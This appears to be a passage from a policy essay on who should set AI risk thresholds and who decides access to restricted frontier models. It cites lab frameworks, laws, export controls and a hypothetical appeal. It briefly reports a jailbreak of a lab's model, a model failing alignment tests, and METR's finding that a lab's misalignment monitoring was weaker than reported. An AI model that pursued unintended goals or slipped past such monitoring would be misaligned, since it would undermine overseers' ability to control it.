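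Access matters as much as publication. According to the Council's article, evaluators usually see a model only when its developer agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff, to verify safety practices and report incidents. That would be a large improvement on Google's fixed set of documents. But unless a law or binding contract guaranteed the access, Anthropic could end it after an awkward finding.

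## Who should decide which AI capabilities are too dangerous

### One company's biology threshold

Frontier labs have already written their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Most covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

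Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that now stands in the way of new weapons. Anthropic spells out what that means:

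- The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.
- With the model, the team could do everything from designing the weapon to releasing it.
- Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- The weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.
- "Without the model" means a world with no AI better than the best models of 2023.

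No lab can directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because the test would involve making it. Staff must infer the answer from safer exercises, and Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be conclusive.

The labs also word their thresholds differently. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below are as METR quoted them in December 2025.

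| Threshold | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | People with low to medium resources | Cause more expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with scientific training | Design and release a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |

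The last column matters because a lab that compared each model only with its predecessor might find only a small increase each time and never cross a threshold. A fixed baseline prevents this, but no experiment can show whether that baseline should be 2021 or 2023.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives public officials a vote in its process for deciding on AI risks. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety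 Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

### Loosened promises and a shelved model

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, and the second sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list if other companies do not.

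The two lists differ noticeably on novel weapons. Anthropic thinks developers need to be able to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing a model or bypassing its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard itself. It promises instead to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

Anthropic's reason is that a lab that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals, which is a serious concern. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors. It also accepts that the problem calls for rules that bind everyone, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough.

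Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Thresholds need correcting as knowledge improves, but a company whose model is close to a threshold has an interest in where that threshold is moved.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays criticism of the revised policy from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and listed decisions that had cost it business, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying its Mythos model.

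OpenAI recently applied its framework even though this delayed some of its own work. Under the framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model met this definition. It paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold.

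OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A successor came out in November, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A lab can evidently hold back a product while its rivals press ahead. But OpenAI set the standard, judged the model against it and could have changed the standard or its judgement.

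### What the law adds

These voluntary frameworks became a model for legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it does not set a capability threshold or a maximum probability of such an incident. California can therefore fine a lab up to $1 million for breaking the lab's own rules, but it can do little if those rules are weak, which is also a gap in Google's proposed audits.

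Such a law also gives labs a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that makes no binding commitments about the models it uses internally. Amodei defends this too on grounds of flexibility.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule in June 2025, a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Federal law may still override both states' laws. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would displace significant parts of state law. Calvin thinks the bill would also make it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded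 that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

The European Union gives a public authority more control. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers still propose the thresholds, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to reject them. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

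### Measuring, estimating and accepting

A threshold combines three judgements that need different kinds of knowledge. Testers measure what a model can do. Analysts estimate how much harm people could cause with it, and how likely that harm is. Somebody then decides how much of that risk to accept in return for the model's benefits.

The probability that an AI model contributes to a disaster depends partly on how many people want to commit mass murder and can obtain the materials, which nobody can discover by testing the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose testers establish, with perfect accuracy, that a team using a certain model to make a pathogen has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing a million people. If five teams try each year, the yearly probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If one team tries every twenty years, it is 1 in 1,000,000.

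Waiting for evidence would not help much either. A century without a disaster would be 99 per cent likely at the higher risk and 99.99 per cent likely at the lower one, so it would be only very weak evidence for the lower estimate. It would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000.

Even if everyone knew the true probability, they might disagree about whether to accept the risk. The higher risk averages 100 deaths a year and the lower one averages a single death. If the model's medical discoveries saved 500 lives a year, both risks would look worth taking on average. But a person could reasonably refuse the higher risk, or both, because losing a million people at once might also destroy the institutions everyone else depends on. The people who die may also not be the ones who would have benefited.

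Existing safety rules do not settle the question. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a 1 in 1 million yearly risk of death to an individual as broadly acceptable. If all eight billion people alive were equally exposed to the invented pathogen, both risks would be well below that level, since even the higher one would give each person a 1 in 80 million chance of dying from it in a given year.

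The same document calls an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed a million people would have to be rarer than 1 in 100 million a year, and both risks would exceed that limit. The agency wrote these limits for industrial hazards, not pandemics, but the result depends heavily on whether a regulator considers the risk to each person or the size of the disaster.

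When labs decide separately, the public can also face more total risk than any one lab judged acceptable. If ten labs each released a model with an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly risk, the combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000, even if every lab stayed within its own limit.

The nuclear industry offers a precedent for separating the steps. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners set the level of risk that reactors should not exceed, in 1986, after public consultation. They decided that for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents.

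### What METR could verify

Anthropic's arrangements with METR give the best recent evidence of how far outsiders can check a lab's judgements. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR relied on other evidence, some of it from Anthropic, to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

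In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The resulting paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

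METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would conclude.

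METR also disagreed with Anthropic over automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, with far greater access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Experts can therefore agree about the danger and still be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold the lab set itself.

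Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. If METR finds an argument inadequate, nobody can make Anthropic improve it or delay a model. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic but cannot impose consequences beyond bad publicity.

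OpenAI began a similar scheme in November with METR and three other organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These procedures could make the assessors more independent, but OpenAI can end its scheme, as Anthropic can end its own.

### Who should take each step

An SRO's staff would be well placed to measure capabilities. They could compare models from several labs and, as Hassabis proposes, keep some tests secret. The supervisor should repeat a sample of the tests with its own experts. Otherwise, a clean result would depend on an organisation the labs fund, as Andersen's clean peer review depended on another accounting firm.

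Even measuring a model's capabilities involves choosing how to treat inconclusive results. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous. Another lab with the same scores might wait for proof of danger before tightening its own. The supervisor should decide which side bears the burden of proof before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which company the rule will hurt.

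The SRO should have a smaller role in estimating harm. Its staff would know how models work, but intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to build weapons, and health officials know more about how quickly a country could contain an outbreak. The supervisor could bring these people together and publish a range of estimates with the main assumptions, keeping secret only what would help an attacker. Independent scientists could then challenge the assumptions, such as the guess of five teams a year in the invented example.

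The legislature should decide how much risk to accept. The decision exposes some people to danger for the benefit of others, and legislators are the only people in this chain whom voters elect to make such decisions and can remove. They could limit the total risk from all frontier models combined, specify how cautiously the supervisor must treat uncertain estimates, and require it to set thresholds on that basis, so they wouldn't need to set test scores themselves. They should also set a date for reviewing the limit.

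A limit of this kind might create a false sense of precision, because honest estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A supervisor under pressure could choose whichever assumptions let a model through, which is a good reason to make the supervisor publish its assumptions and use the cautious end of the range. The limit should still be stated, because otherwise somebody at a lab or an SRO would choose one without telling the public.

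People outside an AI lab's home country have the least say in its risk decisions and may have as much to lose as people inside it. Most of the people killed by a pathogen made with a model's help could live abroad, where they cannot vote for the home country's legislature. The EU can exclude a model from its own market, but this does not protect Europeans from someone who misuses the model elsewhere.

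An international agreement on acceptable risk would answer this objection best, but governments could take years to negotiate one. Meanwhile, a US supervisor could share its estimates with foreign regulators, answer their objections before approving a threshold, and give foreign deaths the same weight as American ones. People abroad would still have no vote, but their governments could contest a decision before it took effect.

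In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve human freedom and control. Engineers can measure how a model compares with people, but how much control people should keep depends on the kind of society they want. OpenAI's leaders are entitled to propose an answer, but their expertise gives them no special right to make that choice for everyone else.

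### The case for leaving it to experts

Some would leave all three steps to experts. Most people find it hard to grasp the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 1,000,000, and legislators can overreact to a recent scare or neglect a danger that has not yet killed anyone. Models also improve within months, while a law may take years. The steps overlap, too. For example, the benchmark scores Hassabis would use to decide who belongs to his standards body already reflect somebody's view of which abilities matter. Societies already let specialists make life-and-death decisions, as when a drug regulator approves a medicine with rare but fatal side effects.

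The example of the drug regulator gives this case only limited support. Its scientists apply a standard of safety and effectiveness that a legislature chose and can change. They weigh a medicine's risks mostly for patients who may benefit from it and can usually refuse it, whereas nobody can refuse exposure to a pathogen that a stranger made with a model's help.

AI experts may also differ from the public in how they see the benefits. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of US adults. The experts may be right, since they know more about the technology. But many of them earn their living from it and are less likely than other people to lose their jobs to it. Being able to explain a risk to the public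 doesn't make them the right people to accept it on everyone's behalf.

A better objection is that the steps overlap, because every test involves judgements about what matters. Experts cannot avoid these judgements, but they can state them, report their results as a range and leave the choice of limit to someone else. The need for speed is a reason to let the supervisor act within a limit that the legislature has already set.

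### What people say when asked

Polls suggest the public wants outside control of AI but does not much trust any of the likely controllers. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts over the following months. Among the public, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among the experts, the figures were 53 and 55 per cent.

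Survey respondents give clearer answers about particular powers. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. In a late 2024 survey of 3,513 people in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

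These answers are consistent with a system in which experts do the testing and public officials can intervene, but they do not show that people approve of an SRO. The surveys predate the 2026 proposals, and respondents who favour "independent experts" may not mean people paid by the labs. The answers also do not show how much risk people would accept, which is hard to learn from responses given after a few seconds' thought.

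Citizens' assemblies give a small, randomly chosen group time to hear evidence and argue about it. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 residents over three weekends to discuss the role of AI in Europe. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote online on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Neither exercise asked people to set a limit on catastrophic risk.

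A citizens' assembly could judge which AI capabilities are too dangerous if it had specific options to compare. Members might hear from virologists, patients and lab engineers, then choose between a model that saves 500 lives a year at one level of risk and a more restricted model that saves 200 at a much lower one. The organisers would have considerable influence because they would pick the witnesses and the options. Sixty people also cannot consent to a danger on behalf of everyone else. An assembly should therefore advise the legislature, which would have to explain in public if it chose a higher risk limit than the assembly recommended.

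## Who should decide who gets access to the most capable models

A legislature can limit the risk from AI models without knowing who will use them, but an access decision grants or refuses a model to a particular hospital, company or country. Like a person refused a visa, an applicant refused access can reasonably ask why, whether similar applicants got it, and who can correct a mistake. Refusal can also do harm. A hospital without the best tool for finding flaws in its software may face attackers who have one, and a security company without it may lose customers to a competitor. Access decisions therefore depend even more than risk thresholds do on fair and open procedure, which Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy.

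Three restrictions in 2026 show how far actual decisions were from that standard.

| | Mythos Preview, from April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic, in talks with the government | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Under what power | A company's freedom to choose its customers | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | No legal order |
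| Who went without | Everyone Anthropic had not selected | Foreign nationals under the order, all customers in practice | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| What the public learned | Some partners' names and the general criteria | The order's text, after Bloomberg published it | That a restriction existed, but not the criteria |

### How Anthropic chose who could use Mythos

In April Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead offered the model to selected organisations to repair their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

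The government had no formal part in the programme, but when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, officials objected over security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that computing power was "not a constraint". On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. It did not explain how the two sides had resolved the disagreement.

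Anthropic's announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the clearest account of how the company chose new partners. They had to meet its security requirements and have software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, since repairing widely used software protects many people who never apply for access. But it puts small organisations last, however badly they need help. Anthropic did not name the new partners or describe any way to contest a refusal.

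Choosing who gets access also affects competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security services, and a smaller rival without Mythos may struggle to match them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to favour the two companies, but outsiders cannot compare the companies it accepted with those it left out.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that organisations can now apply for the latest version through two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. An open application is fairer than an invitation, because somebody at least has to consider the request.

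### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable models are versions of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

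Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company verbally about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish the evidence others needed to judge for themselves.

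The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also had to treat using the model as receiving an export, although users see only the model's answers, not its code or parameters.

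The best argument for the department's position is that a foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a risk Anthropic itself has warned about. The essay replies that the department has not previously treated the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

The dispute ended before a court could settle the question. The department let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks as a reason. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are, according to Fortune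 (2026). These commitments may be good, but Anthropic made them in private while its main product was off the market, and its customers had no say.

### Who approved OpenAI's customers

Two White House offices asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20 and described a staff memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the government was approving customers one at a time.

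OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was vaguer. It said only that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

OpenAI announced a full release on 7 July, after CAISI had tested the model. A White House official then denied that the government had cleared anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. A customer that failed to get GPT-5.6 in June would have had nobody to appeal to, because OpenAI and the White House could each have said the other was responsible. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs an identifiable decision-maker, and an informal request makes it easy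 to avoid having one.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an order meant to make this process more regular ten days before the Fable restrictions. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
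2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that developers keep control over when they release a model. But participation is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not be told the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,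 Early Government Access*, add that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, but CAISI could explain its decisions more openly. The order gives neither applicants nor developers a right they can enforce in court, but it directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

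The rest of the process has been largely secret. In July officials were negotiating standards to clarify who could have access to new models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). They finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

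By September a coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies received. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have a good reason to keep the cyber tests classified, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners, because publishing the grounds for refusing a hospital, for example, would not help anyone break into it.

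At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Meanwhile, labs continued to restrict access themselves. When OpenAI announced Astra's wider release, it initially reserved the model's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

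### Keeping a discovery secret

Two labs have restricted access to knowledge rather than to a model. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The labs reported them to the US government and described "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

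The labs have restricted access to the findings and do not plan to publish their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they have not named an affected algorithm either. But they have told people to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both labs now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

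Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and a flaw in the mathematics is much harder to repair than a bug in a program, so the labs were probably right to withhold the details.

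Leaving the decision to two companies and one government is harder to justify, because outside experts cannot check the labs' assurance that there is no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, while a joint notice from three federal bodies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The notices could both be true if an attack would be serious but difficult. But a bank in Jakarta deciding how urgently to replace its systems would still need to know which one to rely on.

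The NSA also has mixed interests. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to keep a weakness secret for longer than public safety requires. In this case it urged everyone to change systems, which counts against that suspicion. Next time, a small panel of independent cryptographers, some from other countries, could check the findings in confidence and recommend a date for publication. An SRO run by labs would be a poor substitute, because it would spread the secret among more companies without adding anyone who could represent the people at risk.

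### A hospital network appeals

Suppose four hospitals in Ghana share a computer system and treat 300,000 patients a year. They apply to a US lab for a restricted model that finds security flaws, and the lab refuses. Suppose also that Congress has created an SRO like the one in Thomas's July plan.

To contest a decision, the hospitals first need to know that the lab has made one. If the lab chooses partners by invitation, hospitals it doesn't invite may never receive a refusal. If the government objected through a confidential letter, the lab might not feel free to tell them who really decided. Labs also compete for customers and would rather not reveal how many applicants they turn away. The SRO could require labs to answer in writing within ten working days and name whoever made the decision.

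The hospitals then need reasons they can act on. If the lab thinks that they are too small, that their security is too weak to protect the model, or that it lacks the computing power to serve them, it can safely say so. Giving reasons is harder if an intelligence agency suspects that one of their technicians works with criminals, because revealing the evidence might expose an informant. The lab could still say that the concern is about a member of staff rather than the hospitals themselves, and let them propose a different team. Even this might alert the technician, so in some cases only the reviewer should hear the reason.

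Review by the SRO would be the most awkward step. Thomas's plan lets labs appeal but describes no appeal by a refused customer, so Congress would have to add one. The lab would not want engineers from rival companies to see its customer records or the details of its safeguards. One rival might hope to sell the hospitals a competing product, and all of them might uphold the refusal to avoid a precedent that would bind them later. Only independent reviewers with no current or recent job at a lab should hear the case.

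The supervisor could see intelligence that the SRO could not, and would not be selling a rival product. But if another part of the government had asked for the refusal, the supervisor would be reviewing its own government's decision. A hospital in Ghana, unlike one in Ohio, would also have no member of Congress to press the agency for an answer. The statute should therefore require the supervisor to answer foreign applicants by the same deadline as American ones, and let a security-cleared advocate see the secret evidence and argue for the hospitals.

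A court would be the most independent reviewer but probably the least useful. The current executive order gives the hospitals no enforceable rights, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agency decisions. Even with a new right to sue, the hospitals would need American lawyers, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A ruling would also come too late. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so if the hospitals won their case after two years, they might gain a tool that criminals had already been using for a year.

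The hospitals could get help sooner if, while the review continued, the lab or a trusted security company scanned their systems and sent them a list of flaws to fix, without giving them access to the model. Their software suppliers may already have access, in which case some repairs will reach the hospitals anyway. But somebody at the hospitals still has to install the repairs, and a small network may need help with that too.

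### Lab, self-regulator or government

The lab is in the best position to make the first decision because it knows what the model can do, can monitor how customers use it and can cut off anyone who misuses it. But the lab has reasons to favour large customers, business partners and organisations that improve its standing with the government. Published criteria would limit this favouritism only if someone checks how the lab applies them.

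An SRO could verify an applicant's identity and security once, so that a small hospital would not have to prove itself separately to each lab. It could also compare labs' refusals by applicants' size, sector and country, and ask a lab to explain any pattern that looked unfair. But it should not choose the customers, because if it wrongly rejected a hospital, every lab might turn that hospital away. Competing labs that jointly refuse a customer may also break antitrust law.

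Voters can hold governments responsible, and governments know more than companies do about hostile states and criminal groups. But a government could use access for political ends. It could reward a loyal company with early access, punish a critic by blocking its product, or offer a model to another country in return for a trade concession. It might also overreach. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the June restrictions undercut the president's own strategy for winning the global AI race.

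The 2026 episodes do not prove that the government acted for political reasons. The administration had recently quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software, as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports. Yet OpenAI faced a similar restriction two weeks after the Fable order. When an order is secret, outsiders cannot tell an honest decision from a vindictive one. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* concluded after access had returned that the politics behind the reversal were still unclear.

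Congress could reduce this danger by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, such as weak security or links to attackers, and by requiring strong evidence before anyone excludes a whole nationality. The government could still block access in an emergency, but only by a written order, which would expire after 30 days unless a judge read the evidence and extended it. Judges who hear only the government's side often approve nearly every request, so the cleared advocate should take part here too.

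Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It was asking for protection for itself, but the organisations it denies access to its most capable models have an equally good claim to such a process.
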